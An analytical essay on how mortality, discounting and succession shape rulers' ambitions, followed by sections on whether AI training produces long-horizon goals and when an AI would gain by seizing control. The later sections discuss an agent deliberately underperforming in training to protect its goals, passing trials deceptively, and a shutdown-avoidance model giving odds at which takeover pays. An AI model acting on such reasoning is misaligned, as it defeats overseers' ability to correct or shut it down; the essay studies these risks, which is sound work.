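Giglio, Maggiori and Stroebel (2014), in *Very Long-Run Discount Rates*, found that 100-year leaseholds sold for over 10 per cent less than comparable freeholds. If rents stayed the same for ever, a 10 per cent gap would imply a discount rate of 2.3 per cent, since e^(−2.3) is about a tenth. If rents are expected to grow, the rate can be somewhat higher, and Giglio and colleagues conclude that it is below 2.6 per cent. At 33 per cent, everything after the first century would be worth far less than a penny. In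 a later paper with Andreas Weber, Giglio and colleagues found that discount rates for property fall steeply as the period gets longer, which at least matches the direction of the hyperbolic curve.

The evidence has weakened since. Silva and Szumilo (2026), in *Rates of discount past*, repeated the British part of the study with public records of the same sales. They also found that shorter leases sold for less, but the link disappeared when they compared flats within the same building or accounted for each lease's original length. Neither check had made a difference in the original study. Some of the price gap may therefore reflect the kind of building that has short leases, in which case buyers pay less for the distant future than the original estimate suggests.

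Even if the low rate is right, it does not show that individual buyers care about the next century. A 40-year-old buyer can sell the freehold at 70 to someone younger, who pays for the years after the seller's death. A governor usually cannot sell the future years of an office to a younger politician, so the years after her death are worth something to her only if she cares about who rules then.

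If she discounted at a total of 2.6 per cent a year, a thirty-year wait would multiply her threshold by 2.2 in the simple model. The logarithmic governor would need a 31 per cent chance, and the governor with u(x) = −1/x would still never make the bid.

### People who expect to die early

Discount rates inferred from prices and questionnaires reflect many things besides impatience. A more direct test is to observe people who have reason to expect a shorter life than others. Huntington's disease, an inherited brain disorder, makes this possible. The child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting the mutation, and those who inherit it usually fall ill in middle age and die early. Some learn while young that they have the mutation, from a genetic test or the first symptoms.

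Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013), in *Limited Life Expectancy, Human Capital and Health Investments*, compared people who had faced the same risk of inheriting the Huntington's disease mutation. Those who had it completed less education and job training than those who did not. The elasticity of college attendance with respect to life expectancy was about 1.0, meaning that a 10 per cent shorter life expectancy went with about 10 per cent lower college attendance. A 2012 working paper by Oster and colleagues estimated 0.40 for completing college, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

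College resembles the governor's slow bid, because students pay at the beginning and benefit over the rest of their working lives. The result is therefore good evidence that a shorter life makes slow investments less attractive, as the formula predicts. The main objection is that the disease also impairs thinking, so some people may have given up studying because they were already becoming ill, not because they had fewer years to use a degree. No comparable study exists of people seeking office or wealth, who might also prefer a quick gamble to a slow career if they expected to die young.

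Most people do not know when they will die, so their choices depend on how long they expect to live. Heimer, Myrseth and Schoenle (2019), in *YOLO*, found that young people underestimate their chances of survival and old people overestimate them. In an earlier version, Heimer and colleagues give the example of a 28-year-old man who has a 99.4 per cent chance of living another five years but puts it at 92.8 per cent. He behaves as though his yearly risk of death were about 1.5 per cent, which is the real risk for an American of 67. A 68-year-old with a 71.4 per cent chance of reaching 78 puts it at 82.4 per cent. Heimer and colleagues suggest that people give too much weight to the most noticeable causes of death, which change with age.

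These beliefs seem to affect saving. When Heimer and colleagues put them into a standard model of how people spend and save over a lifetime, the young saved 26 per cent less than they would with accurate beliefs, and retired people ran down their savings 27 per cent more slowly. The model also matched real spending much better with these beliefs, though the percentages depend on its other assumptions.

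The errors matter less to the governor's decision than they seem to. A young governor with the 28-year-old's beliefs would think her risk of dying within five years was twelve times what it is. But if her bid took five years, this would raise the lowest chance of success she would accept by only about 7 per cent, because she would still give the prize most of the weight she should. A 68-year-old governor with a ten-year plan would make the opposite error and accept a chance of success about 13 per cent lower than she should. If ambitious people share these beliefs, the young are slightly too reluctant to begin a long bid and the old are slightly too willing.

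## How mortal rulers plan: heirs, legacy and late-life haste

A ruler already holds power, so she need not fear dying before she gains it. Mortality could still limit her ambitions if she cares little about what happens after her death, but many rulers do care, often because they want their children to succeed them.

### Children who extend a parent's plans

In 1974 the economist Robert Barro asked whether people become richer when their government borrows money and hands it out. A woman who expects to die before taxes rise to repay the loan seems to gain. But if her daughter will pay those taxes, and she cares about her daughter's welfare, she will save the money and leave it to her daughter. The daughter cares about her own children in the same way, so the mother's concern extends to people she will never meet. The family then plans like one person who never dies. This works only if money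 passes between the generations, in either direction. The family's planning stops with anyone who has no children or would not leave them anything.

The discounting formula can include heirs. Let *h* be the yearly chance that a reign ends, whether through death or overthrow. Let *q* be the share of the reign's value that survives its end, which is the chance that the ruler's child succeeds her multiplied by how much she cares about the child's reign compared with her own. Her weight on the future then falls each year at a rate of

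d + h(1 − q)

where *d* is impatience. If she cares only about her own reign, *q* is 0 and the whole risk counts. If her child is certain to succeed her and she values the child's reign as much as her own, *q* is 1 and the risk drops out.

Heirs make a slow bid for power much more attractive. The governor with logarithmic utility needed an 82 per cent chance of winning before she would spend thirty years in poverty to reach the capital. If her descendants would keep whatever she held, and she cared about them as much as herself, a 35 per cent chance would be enough.

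Heirs can also make the governor more cautious. Suppose her daughter could inherit the province but not the throne, so that if the governor took the throne, her family would be left with nothing when she died. Marching would then risk a permanent estate for a prize that lasts one lifetime. If she discounted the future by 3 per cent a year for impatience and faced a 1 per cent yearly risk of death, her threshold for an immediate march would rise by a third.

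### Why a secure ruler might tax less

The economist Mancur Olson compared rulers to two kinds of bandit in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993). A roving bandit takes everything he can carry, so people have no reason to produce more than they can hide. A stationary bandit settles in one place, keeps other thieves out and takes a regular share as tax. If he takes a third of everything his subjects produce, he also gets a third of any extra output from a new road, so he has a reason to build one.

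A ruler's reason to leave his subjects' property alone depends on how long he expects to rule. Suppose he could seize a mill and sell it for 100 gold pieces, or leave it alone and collect 6 a year in tax. Without discounting, he gains by seizing it if he expects to rule for less than 17 years. With discounting, he gains if his total discount rate is above 6 per cent. Olson concluded that a ruler who expects a short reign will confiscate property that a secure one would tax. He also thought that a king who hopes his family will succeed him looks further ahead, which gives his subjects "more reason to be sincere when they say 'long live the king'".

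Tyler Cowen doubts Olson's argument that a long planning horizon makes rulers gentler. In *Are stationary bandits better?* (Marginal Revolution, 2006), he objects that Olson treats rulers much like profit-maximising businesses, and gives Stalin and Mao as examples of stationary bandits. Both ruled for more than a quarter of a century, and millions of their subjects starved. A long horizon makes a ruler gentler if he wants revenue, but gives him more time to remake society if that is his aim.

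### Growth under hereditary rulers

Besley and Reynal-Querol (2017), in *The Logic of Hereditary Rule*, tested Olson's claim about dynasties on 2,097 leaders who held power between 1874 and 2004. They counted a leader as hereditary if a parent or grandparent had also led the country, which was true of 6.4 per cent. They also distinguished countries where a legislature, courts or other bodies tightly constrained the leader from countries with weaker constraints.

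Where constraints on leaders were weak, economies grew by an average of 1.92 per cent a year under hereditary leaders and 0.89 per cent under others. Where constraints were strong, hereditary leaders did no better. After allowing for differences between countries and between years, the advantage under weak constraints was 1.76 percentage points, and estimates across the main comparisons ranged from 0.85 to 1.99. An extra 1.76 points of growth a year over an average hereditary reign of nearly 12 years would make a country more than a fifth richer than it would otherwise have been.

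Hereditary leaders took office younger, at an average age of 42 rather than 53, and stayed more than twice as long. Their own longer reigns explain little of the advantage, which fell only to 1.54 points when Besley and Reynal-Querol accounted for age and length of reign.

One explanation is that the officers, nobles or party bosses who control the succession let a child inherit only if the parent has governed well. This gives the ruler a reason to govern well now so that his child will succeed him after his death. Some evidence supports this. A dynasty had a 4.7 per cent chance of losing power in a typical year, and each extra percentage point of growth over the previous five years reduced that chance by about 2.6 percentage points.

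Besley and Reynal-Querol warn that their results do not show that hereditary rule causes growth. An oil boom in a Gulf monarchy would produce the same pattern whatever the king's plans. The growth advantage was also smaller after 1960, at 0.95 points. Where constraints were weak, hereditary rule was associated with better property protection and infrastructure, but they found no significant effects on the other policies they examined.

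### Heirs who cannot wait

A ruler with an heir may plan further ahead, but the heir may also shorten his reign. A king without a successor cannot convince his supporters that anyone will reward them after he dies, so they begin to look for another patron. If he names a successor, he gives that person a reason to kill him. The economist Gordon Tullock argued that primogeniture, under which the eldest son inherits, solves both problems because a son is young enough to wait for the throne.

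Suppose a king of 45 and his heirs will all live to 65. His son is 23 and will reign for 22 years if he waits, or 42 if he takes the throne now. A brother of 35 will reign for 10 years if he waits, or 30 if he acts now. If a failed plot means death, and only years on the throne count, the son gains by rebelling only if his chance of success is above 52 per cent, while the brother needs only 33 per cent.

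In *Delivering Stability*, Kokkonen and Sundell (2014) tested Tullock's argument on 961 monarchs in 42 European states between 1000 and 1800. They compared primogeniture with election, in which the elite chose a king, usually from the royal family, and with agnatic seniority, in which the throne passed to the ruler's next brother. The average age gap between a monarch and his successor was 22 years under primogeniture and 10 under seniority. They counted monarchs as deposed if domestic rivals murdered them or forced them to abdicate, or if they died in a civil war.

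The last two columns of the table apply the formula above to their data. They assume 3 per cent for impatience and set the yearly chance that a reign ends at one divided by the average reign length.

| Succession | Deposed | Average reign | Followed by a son | Discount rate, own reign only | Discount rate, son's reign valued equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primogeniture | 16% | 21.6 years | 56% | 7.6% | 5.0% |
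| Election | 49% | 12.4 years | 25% | 11.1% | 9.0% |
| Agnatic seniority | 57% | 9.1 years | 22% | 14.0% | 11.6% |

At these rates, a king would leave the mill alone only if he ruled under primogeniture and cared about his son's reign. Under the other two succession rules, even a king who cared about his son's reign would seize it.

Kings who were already secure may have found it easier to introduce primogeniture, which would make the rule look more protective than it was. Kokkonen and Sundell therefore compared periods within the same state, using the 12 states that changed their rules. The risk of deposition was still 66 per cent lower under primogeniture than under election. Lasting differences between states can't explain this result, but whatever made a state more stable could also have led it to change its rule.

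Relatives could protect rulers as well as threaten them. *Blood Is Thicker than Water* (Kokkonen, Krishnarajan and colleagues, 2021) found that large families protected the rulers of 27 European monarchies from being deposed by their elites. Female relatives also reduced the danger from within the family.

Other people also plan around a ruler's death. Monarchs who came to the throne older faced a higher risk of deposition, about 2 per cent more for each year of age, perhaps because they could promise their supporters fewer years of rewards. Opalo (2020), in *Leadership Succession and the Risk of Civil War in Autocratic Europe*, quotes a study of 28 states over 800 years that found successions after a monarch's natural death substantially raised the risk of civil war. These wars became much rarer when hereditary monarchies replaced elective ones. The expectation of a king's death can therefore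 limit his power years in advance, and a clear heir reduces this effect.

### The wish to be remembered

People without children can also care about what happens after they die. Hobbes thought the desire for fame after death was reasonable, although the dead cannot hear praise, because people enjoy looking forward to it and their descendants may benefit from it. That enjoyment ends at death, and a president who wants nothing more would be just as happy if her courtiers lied to her about her future fame. Another president may want the canal she planned to carry ships in a hundred years, whether or not anyone tells her that it will, which gives her a reason to plan for what happens after her death.

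This can make a large difference to an old ruler. A ruler of 70 who has 16 years to live and discounts the future at 3 per cent a year would value yearly recognition that stopped at her death at about 13 times one year's worth. If she cared just as much about recognition after her death, and it lasted for ever, the figure would be about 33 times.

A wish to be remembered may lead one ruler to start a war to regain a lost province and another to retire on time because historians admire Washington for doing so. Fame is also partly a relative need in Keynes's sense, because few rulers in any century become household names. A ruler who wants it may therefore never have enough.

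According to terror management theory, people cope with knowing they will die by holding on to beliefs and groups that will outlast them. To test this, psychologists typically ask some participants to write about their own death and others about an ordinary topic, then ask both groups to judge people who praise or criticise their country. A 2010 review of 277 such experiments found that thinking about death had a fairly strong average effect.

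The effect has replicated poorly. Many Labs 4 repeated one of the classic experiments at 17 laboratories with 1,550 participants and could not reproduce the result, whether or not the original researchers had advised the laboratories. That was one experiment out of hundreds, but it was much larger than most, and journals tend to publish positive findings. The Stanford suggestion that managers could motivate men by having them think about their legacy therefore needs stronger evidence. These experiments also don't test what rulers do, since judging an essay after a few minutes' writing is very different from deciding whether to build a canal or start a war.

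### Old rulers in a hurry

Age makes a thirty-year climb to power less attractive, but not a quick march. An old governor has fewer years left to enjoy victory but also fewer to suffer defeat, so the threshold for a governor with logarithmic utility is 14 per cent at any age.

Age can lead the governor to act sooner if waiting would improve her chances. Suppose she could march now, or spend ten years secretly building an army while keeping her province, and then have a 50 per cent chance of winning. The table uses the American life table and assumes that she has logarithmic utility, is perfectly patient and has no heirs.

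| Age | Lowest chance at which she marches now instead of waiting |
|---|---|
| 40 | 41% |
| 50 | 39% |
| 60 | 36% |
| 70 | 30% |
| 80 | 22% |

A 40-year-old ruler with a 30 per cent chance of winning a war now would wait until her army was ready. At 80, she would attack at once, because she would probably die before then. If she had an heir who shared her aims, the heir could finish the work and she would have no need to hurry. Mortality therefore deters ambitious people from long sacrifices, but it can lead those already close to power to accept worse odds.

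If late-life haste were common, older leaders should start more conflicts. Horowitz, McDermott and Stam (2005), in *Leader Age, Regime Type, and Violent International Relations*, examined more than 100,000 pairs of states between 1875 and 2002 and found that leaders became more likely to begin and escalate military disputes as they aged. The increase was greatest in regimes between democracy and dictatorship and smaller in democracies. In personalist regimes, where power is concentrated in one leader, the relative risk of conflict fell with age.

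Voters may prefer an experienced leader when war already seems likely, which would make older leaders look more warlike than they are. Bertoli, Dafoe and Trager (2024) avoided this problem in *Leader age and international conflict* by studying very close elections between candidates of very different ages. Luck largely decides such elections, so countries that elected the older candidate should otherwise resemble those that elected the younger one. The countries that elected the older candidate were much less likely to engage in military conflict.

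The effect was larger in well-established democracies, and in presidential democracies where the president's party controlled the legislature. Bertoli and colleagues suggest that leaders' personal traits matter more when they have more freedom to act. They cite the Austrian emperor Franz Joseph, who at 23 broke with Russia during the Crimean War against the strong advice of the 80-year-old Metternich.

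The two studies disagree about democracies, and the close elections are better evidence because they account for the reasons voters choose older leaders. They provide no direct evidence about dictators, but the earlier study's results for personalist regimes point the same way, and those regimes should show the effects of age most clearly because one leader decides alone. Neither study supports the idea that old rulers commonly rush into war before they die. A few may still do so, especially if they expect no heir to finish what they started, but an average over many leaders would hide them.

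### What longer lives would change

On 3 September 2025, an open microphone picked up Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping, both 72, talking about longevity as they walked to a military parade in Beijing. Putin's interpreter said that people could receive repeated organ transplants, grow younger and perhaps become immortal. Xi replied that some people predict humans may live to 150 this century. The conversation shows that they were interested in living longer, but not that either planned to rule for another seventy years. Transplants replace single organs and do not stop the brain from ageing.

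Stopping ageing altogether would remove most of mortality's restraint on slow ambitions. If the governor's yearly risk of death stayed at 0.22 per cent, that of a 40-year-old, she would live another 450 years on average. If she were perfectly patient, she would accept thirty years of poverty for a 15 per cent chance of success, compared with 46 per cent with a normal lifespan. If she discounted the future at 3 per cent a year, she would need a 38 per cent chance, so most of the remaining restraint would come from impatience. She would also have less reason to hurry and, like the agent with a 10,000-year horizon, more reason to seek security.

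Longer lives would not protect her from rivals, and could make her heirs more dangerous. A prince whose father will never die gains nothing by waiting, so in the example above he would rebel if he had any chance of success. Her subjects would avoid the civil wars that sometimes follow a ruler's death, but would also lose the opportunity for change that it provides.

A ruler's goals could survive his death. *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual work a human can, could make this technically feasible. A ruler could store many digital copies of a detailed record of his values, and computers could compare the copies to find errors. AI systems built to pursue those values could replace the officials and soldiers who might otherwise betray him, and later systems could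 be exact copies of earlier ones. The paper argues that institutions built this way could last for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

The claim is only that this would be possible under strong conditions. Someone would have to know how to build AI systems that reliably pursue the chosen goals, and the regime would have to be safe from outside rivals who could destroy it. If both conditions held, the AI systems would act as an heir who was certain to succeed the ruler, never grew impatient for the throne and wanted exactly what he wanted. In the formula, *q* would be close to 1, and his own death would hardly matter to his plans. This would not help a ruler who wanted only the comforts of office, but one who wanted his country to obey his principles for ever would no longer need to hurry or to trust his children.

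## Whether training gives AI agents open-ended or long-horizon goals

A ruler who wanted AI systems to carry on his work after his death would first have to give them his goals. Developers cannot set a modern AI system's goals directly. They train it by having it attempt tasks many times and adjusting the numbers inside it until it scores well, and its goals result from that process. Whether an AI agent (a system that takes a series of actions to reach a goal) can ever be satisfied, or stops caring after some date, therefore depends on its training.

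### What reward, episodes and discounting do to a goal

Reinforcement learning, a common way of training agents, gives the agent a number called a *reward* after some or all of its actions and makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. An *episode* is the stretch of activity over which the method adds up the reward, such as one game of chess or one attempt to repair a program. The *discount factor*, γ, is the weight of a reward one step later compared with the same reward now, so a reward *t* steps away has a weight of γ^t. Like the discount rate, it sets how much less later rewards count, but per step instead of per year.

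| Discount factor | Steps until a reward loses half its weight | Present value of 1 unit at every step for ever |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 1,000 |

How far ahead a discount factor reaches depends on how long each step takes. With a factor of 0.99 per step, an agent that acts once a day gives half weight to a reward about ten weeks away, while one that acts every second gives half weight to a reward little more than a minute away.

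Developers choose the reward and the discount factor, but these do not determine what the agent ends up wanting. Similarly, a police chief whose superiors promote her when recorded crime falls may come to want less crime, better crime figures or promotion. Her superiors cannot tell which of these she wants as long as all three occur together.

The same difficulty arises with a goal's time horizon. Suppose developers train an agent to run a simulated shop for 30 days at a time and reward it with the profit. A $100 repair would save $10 a month for ten years. An agent that cares about the next ten years would make the repair and gain $1,100 over that time, but it would end the 30 days with $90 less profit than an agent that cares only about that month. Training therefore pushes against the longer-term goal. If nothing in the simulation pays off after day 30, the two agents behave identically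 and training favors neither.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses the term "beyond-episode goals" for goals that extend past the end of a training episode. An agent might acquire one early in training because nothing in its tasks taught it to stop caring about the shop after day 30. If it later understood that it was in training, it might deliberately skip the repair, because a poor score would lead to changes in its goals. Its good scores would then no longer be evidence of a short horizon. Developers can also reward longer plans unintentionally. If they ran ten agents in real shops and kept the one that had earned the most after a year, they would be selecting for profit over a year, whatever the official length of an episode.

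Training can also leave open whether an agent's goal is bounded. Suppose the shop never makes more than $10,000 in an episode. One agent's utility is linear in money, while another's has a ceiling, with utility 1 − e^(−w/1,000,000) from *w* dollars. The linear agent would value a coin toss between $10,000 and nothing at $5,000, and the other would value it at about $4,988. No ordinary training run would reveal so small a difference. But if offered a choice between a guaranteed $1 million and a coin toss for $1 billion, the linear agent would toss the coin and the other would take the million. Developers who wanted the cautious agent would have to train it on choices about very large sums, as Forethought proposes, and hope that what it learned from hypothetical millions carried over to real ones.

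### How long a task takes and how far a goal reaches

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, publishes a "time horizon" for each model, which is how long skilled people need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. It measures skill, not how far ahead the model's goals reach. A model could finish a job that takes an engineer two days and have no goal beyond passing the tests at the end.

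The two are still likely to be connected. A company that wants an agent to run a research programme for three years needs it to prefer results in the third year to quick ones in the first, so it has a reason to train that preference. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, points out that this reason has limits, because people often plan years ahead but rarely a hundred years, so few customers will pay for an agent that cares about the next century. Carlsmith also sees a weak point in the standard argument for AI takeover, which often assumes that an AI will care about the whole future, because training an agent to earn money over the next year supports only a goal that reaches a year.

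To motivate a takeover, a goal needs to extend only far enough ahead for the agent to take control and then use it. An agent that must bring coffee in five minutes gains nothing from a plan for world domination that takes a week. Grace gives a similar example of a person who cares most about winning a timed chess game, and so should not spend the time gathering money to invest in better chess. But if an AI could take control in a month, a one-year goal would leave it eleven months to benefit. Short horizons therefore protect people better against slow routes to power than against fast ones, as they did with the governor.

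### The argument that an AI would always want more

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think that an AI far more capable than humans would probably not leave people alone, however much it had. They explain why in *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, using the example of a diver whose equipment fails. She will fight to reach the surface, but she won't stockpile oxygen once she has enough. She would probably still accept vastly more wealth if it came easily, and they hope she would keep improving the world for as long as she could do so with little effort. Like the rich saver in Carroll's account, she has one desire that can be satisfied and another that can't, so she will never be fully satisfied.

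Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to produce agents with many strange and complicated wants. Only one of these needs to be open-ended for the agent's ambition to be open-ended, and this becomes more likely as the number of wants grows. For example, if an agent had 20 wants, each with an independent one in ten chance of being open-ended, there would be an 88 per cent chance that at least one was open-ended.

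An AI with a limited goal can still use unlimited resources. An AI that only wanted to paint one car red could spend ever more energy making sure the car was red, as Bostrom's agent does with its paperclips, and building defences to stop anyone repainting it. An AI that wanted to protect something until the end of time would have a reason to prepare for aliens who might arrive in millions of years.

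An AI wouldn't need to hate anyone to do any of this. Yudkowsky and Soares compare people's position with that of chimpanzees, which are endangered although many humans care about them and hardly any wish them harm. Humans also want land and timber, and they can take the chimpanzees' forests as well as keep the territory they already have. An AI could likewise use both the Earth and the rest of the solar system. It would give up little by leaving the Earth to people, but it would still need some reason to do so.

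Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that people would probably fare badly even if the AI could be satisfied. It might want a whole galaxy, and it might regard people as rivals for those resources, or as a danger, since they could build a second superintelligence. Even an AI that wanted only a few solar systems would get them most directly by using the Earth's resources first, which would make the planet uninhabitable. If it cared nothing for people, it would have no reason to take a more careful route.

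If most of an AI's wants could be fully satisfied, even a faint concern for people might decide what it did with its remaining resources. Yudkowsky and Soares reject this hope in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*. They imagine an AI with billions of preferences, one of which is for free people to get what they want, and suppose it spends a billionth of the universe on that. They argue that its other preferences would interfere, just as people who love nature might still rid it of parasites that eat animals alive. An AI that was fond of people might therefore want to alter them. It could also interpret the preference badly, for example by granting every wish until somebody wished for humanity's destruction, or by governing people forever by the values of the 2020s.

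These steps are not equally strong. It follows logically that a single open-ended want makes the whole set impossible to satisfy. The claim that training will produce such a want is a prediction, and the shop example shows only that training might fail to prevent it. The claim that even a satisfied AI would ruin the Earth assumes that it could do so without effective resistance.

### When seizing control would pay

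The argument also assumes that a weak open-ended desire is as dangerous as a strong one. This is true if an agent can take resources without risk or sacrifice. If taking them is risky, it depends on whether there is a limit to how much the agent values satisfying the desire.

Suppose an agent gets 1 unit of utility from its ordinary desires while it cooperates with people, and would get 0 if it tried to seize control and failed. It also has a weak desire for resources that adds 0.0001 per unit, and victory would bring 1,000,000 units. Victory is then worth 101, so the agent would rebel if its chance of success were above about 1 per cent. If the desire for resources could never add more than 0.01 in total, it would still be open-ended, because more resources would always help a little. But victory would be worth at most 1.01, so the agent would rebel only if its chance of success were above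 about 99 per cent.

Carlsmith lists other conditions that must hold before it is rational for an AI to seize control. The AI has to make plans, act on them consistently and understand the world well enough to notice that it could take control. It must also care about what happens in the world over a long enough period. Developers are likely to build in most of this deliberately, because a good assistant needs the same abilities to organise a birthday party or run a company.

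The choice then depends on the agent's incentives, including its chance of success, how bad failure would be, how much better victory would be than the best peaceful alternative, and how strongly the agent objects to the steps involved, such as lying or killing. Carlsmith argues that the standard case for alarm makes most of these irrelevant by assuming that the AI could win very easily and in many ways. An agent that is almost certain to succeed need not worry about failure, and if there are many routes, an agent with a trained aversion to lying may find one that doesn't count as lying by its own definition.

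If an agent is far from certain to succeed, the details of what it wants start to matter. They will matter most for the AI systems that come before any all-powerful one. Carlsmith thinks those systems could help people make later ones safe, so what they want is important even if the same desires would not restrain a superintelligence.

### What the critics dispute

In his 2016 talk *Superintelligence*, published on Idle Words, the web developer Maciej Cegłowski argues against the assumption that intelligence brings ambition. He says the smartest person he ever met was a roommate who did nothing but lie around, smoke cannabis and play World of Warcraft. He suggests an AI might do little except use its great powers of persuasion to get people to bring it brownies.

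Cegłowski's roommate shows that a brilliant person can lack ambition, and those who worry about AI agree. Their orthogonality thesis, which holds that intelligence can go with almost any final goal, allows for lazy geniuses. But nobody was selecting the roommate for a job, whereas a company that trained a lazy system would get nothing for its money and would keep training the system until it worked hard. A hardworking system could still have modest wants, as Forethought's would.

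Cegłowski rejects the extreme form of the orthogonality thesis, in which a mind that can discuss Shakespeare wants nothing but paperclips. He argues that complex minds probably have complex motivations, and that a paperclip maximiser would be more likely to write poems about paperclips than to destroy the universe. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that an AI's wants may be complicated, but think this makes it less likely to be satisfied. Neither side is right in general. A person's many wants restrain her because they compete for her time, so a lawyer who enters parliament has fewer free evenings. An AI that can run many copies of itself might write the poems and gather resources at the same time.

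Zador and LeCun argue in Scientific American that an AI would not want power for its own sake, because AI never had to evolve and so lacks the survival instinct that leads to the impulse to dominate others. The usual reply is that an agent can want to survive as a means to something else. Tarsney cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead, and offers a more formal version. An agent that no longer exists can't change the probabilities of different futures. If it survives, it can usually get those same probabilities by doing nothing, and it has other options too, so survival is useful for almost any goal.

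The wish to rank above other people seems to be the human desire least likely to run out, and a system without our evolutionary history has no obvious reason to share it. However, developers train language models on huge amounts of human writing, much of it about people with this desire, so a model might learn it from us.

Grace questions whether useful AI systems will be maximisers. She accepts that an agent which always does whatever best serves a fixed goal would tend to seek control of everything, unless its goal were easy to satisfy or concerned only the near future. But she describes a range of systems between a thermostat and such an agent. A system built from a huge number of rules, such as "if the body is in the hallway, move north", might tidy a house reliably without ever looking for new ways to keep it tidy. An AI that tries to make Walmart profitable could analyse rivals and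 plan strategy without considering whether to manipulate everybody's brain, because people in its role don't do that. Grace adds that employers often prefer staff who predictably follow rules to staff who advance the company in unforeseen ways.

Such systems might become more like maximisers by noticing and correcting their own inconsistencies. Grace doubts that this would work reliably. She imagines an agent that prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it sometimes treats oranges as better than pears and sometimes as worse, so it decides to value the two equally, but its preferences are still circular.

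The main objection is that people will want AI to do things nobody has managed before, such as preventing all diseases. A system that reliably achieves something new has to find new ways to do it, and many of those would involve getting money, computers or influence. Demand has also changed since 2022, when Grace described a possible future in which people mostly wanted systems that transform text or pictures without pursuing outcomes in the world. Companies now compete to sell agents that carry out long tasks on their own. That weakens her suggestion that agents might stay rare, but not her point that an agent can pursue an outcome without maximising it.

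Some argue that training will probably give AI agents goals that reach past the end of an episode, because far more possible goals do so than stop there. The machine-learning researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in 2024 that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks memorise their training examples and fail on new ones, because far more possible networks do that than learn the general pattern. In practice, trained networks usually generalise well. The reply removes one reason to expect long-horizon goals without showing that goals will be short-horizon. For example, "make the shop money" may be easier to learn than "make the shop money until day 30", whichever kind of goal is more numerous.

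The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that AI is a normal technology, think that careless power-seeking would be noticed early. Organisations give a system important decisions only after it has performed reliably in less important ones, and a system that seized resources to complete a minor task would fail those trials. This argument works well against the literal-minded paperclip maximiser, but less well against an agent that has a beyond-episode goal, understands the trials and behaves well to pass them. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem for developers to address during development and after release, so the disagreement is about whether developers could detect it in time.

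### What different kinds of agent would do with power

Tarsney's proof that no general measure of power can rank everything an agent might do is based on a choice between two options. Suppose ten futures are possible. One option lets an agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. The other lets it make any one future three times as likely as each of the others, giving that future a 25 per cent chance.

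Suppose an agent faces ten possible futures and can either rule one out or raise the chance of one to 25 per cent, with the remaining futures equally likely. An agent that is easy to please considers nine of the futures excellent and one terrible. It rules out the terrible one, which guarantees an excellent result, because the other option would leave an 8 per cent chance of the terrible future. An agent that is hard to please wants only one of the ten. It takes the 25 per cent chance, because ruling out one of the others would give it only an 11 per cent chance. Both agents use power, but the easily pleased one uses it to protect itself from a bad outcome.

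An agent with limited wants resembles the easily pleased one, so people might be able to keep it cooperative by protecting it from the few outcomes it considers terrible. If they protect it less, it has a stronger motive to protect itself. Tarsney adds that even the most powerful people today have nothing close to absolute power, and that in such a world seeking it carries great risks and can rule out attractive alternatives such as "a quiet, carefree, private life". An AI that valued something similar, such as uninterrupted work on interesting problems, would have a reason not to seek power. But Tarsney does not claim that real AI systems will have randomly chosen goals, or that developers will fail to give them good ones, so his results do not show how common either kind of agent will be.

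### Shutdown compared with death

Winning power usually doesn't save a person from dying. A queen has no more years to live than she had as a princess, so mortality reduces what the crown is worth to her. But the main threat to an AI may be that people will shut it down. In that case, taking control from them would remove the threat, which makes control worth more to the AI.

A simple model by Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, shows the size of the effect. An agent earns a reward of 1 at every step while it is running. At each step, people shut it down with probability *p*, after which it earns nothing. If it cooperates for ever, its expected discounted reward is

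1 / (1 − γ(1 − p))

It can instead spend the first step taking control, at a cost of *C*, and then earn 1 at every step for ever without any danger of shutdown. That is worth

γ / (1 − γ) − C

With a discount factor of 0.99 and a 1 per cent risk of shutdown at each step, cooperating is worth 50.25 and taking control is worth 99 − *C*. The agent therefore gains about 49 steps of reward minus *C* by taking control. With a discount factor of 0.9, cooperating is worth 9.17 and taking control is worth 9 − *C*, so taking control leaves the agent worse off even if *C* is zero. The agent gives up a step of reward immediately and places little weight on the distant steps it would save. If the risk is 1 per cent and *C* is zero, the two options are equal when the discount factor is about 0.91. A higher risk can motivate a less patient agent. If the risk is 10 per cent at each step, an agent with a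 discount factor of 0.9 gains about 3.7 steps of reward minus *C*.

Saklakov assumes that the attempt always succeeds. Suppose instead that a failed attempt leads to immediate shutdown, and that trying costs nothing else. The lowest chance of success that the agent would accept is then the value of cooperating divided by the value of control:

| Discount factor | Gain if success is certain, in steps | Lowest acceptable chance of success |
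|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.2 | Never |
| 0.95 | 2.2 | 88% |
| 0.99 | 48.75 | 51% |
| 0.999 | 908 | 9% |

All four rows assume a 1 per cent risk of shutdown at each step. A patient agent is much more willing to gamble than an impatient one, but at a discount factor of 0.99 it still needs slightly better than even odds.

A person in the same model behaves differently. If she faces a 1 per cent risk of dying at each step that ruling would not reduce, and her discount factor is 0.99, staying at home is worth 50.25, as it was for the AI. Seizing power is worth 49.25, because she loses one step of reward while she takes over and then faces the same risk as before. The AI gains nearly 49 steps by seizing power under the same 1 per cent risk. Real people can also face dangers that power can remove, such as prison or assassins, which gave the governor in a dangerous country more reason to march.

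The agent in Saklakov's model gets no more reward per step from ruling than from cooperating. It wants control only to keep what it already has, so making its wants satiable would not remove the motive. Developers could instead make shutdown rarer, or train the agent to dislike taking control. This aversion would count as part of *C*, and at a discount factor of 0.99 it would have to outweigh 49 steps of reward.

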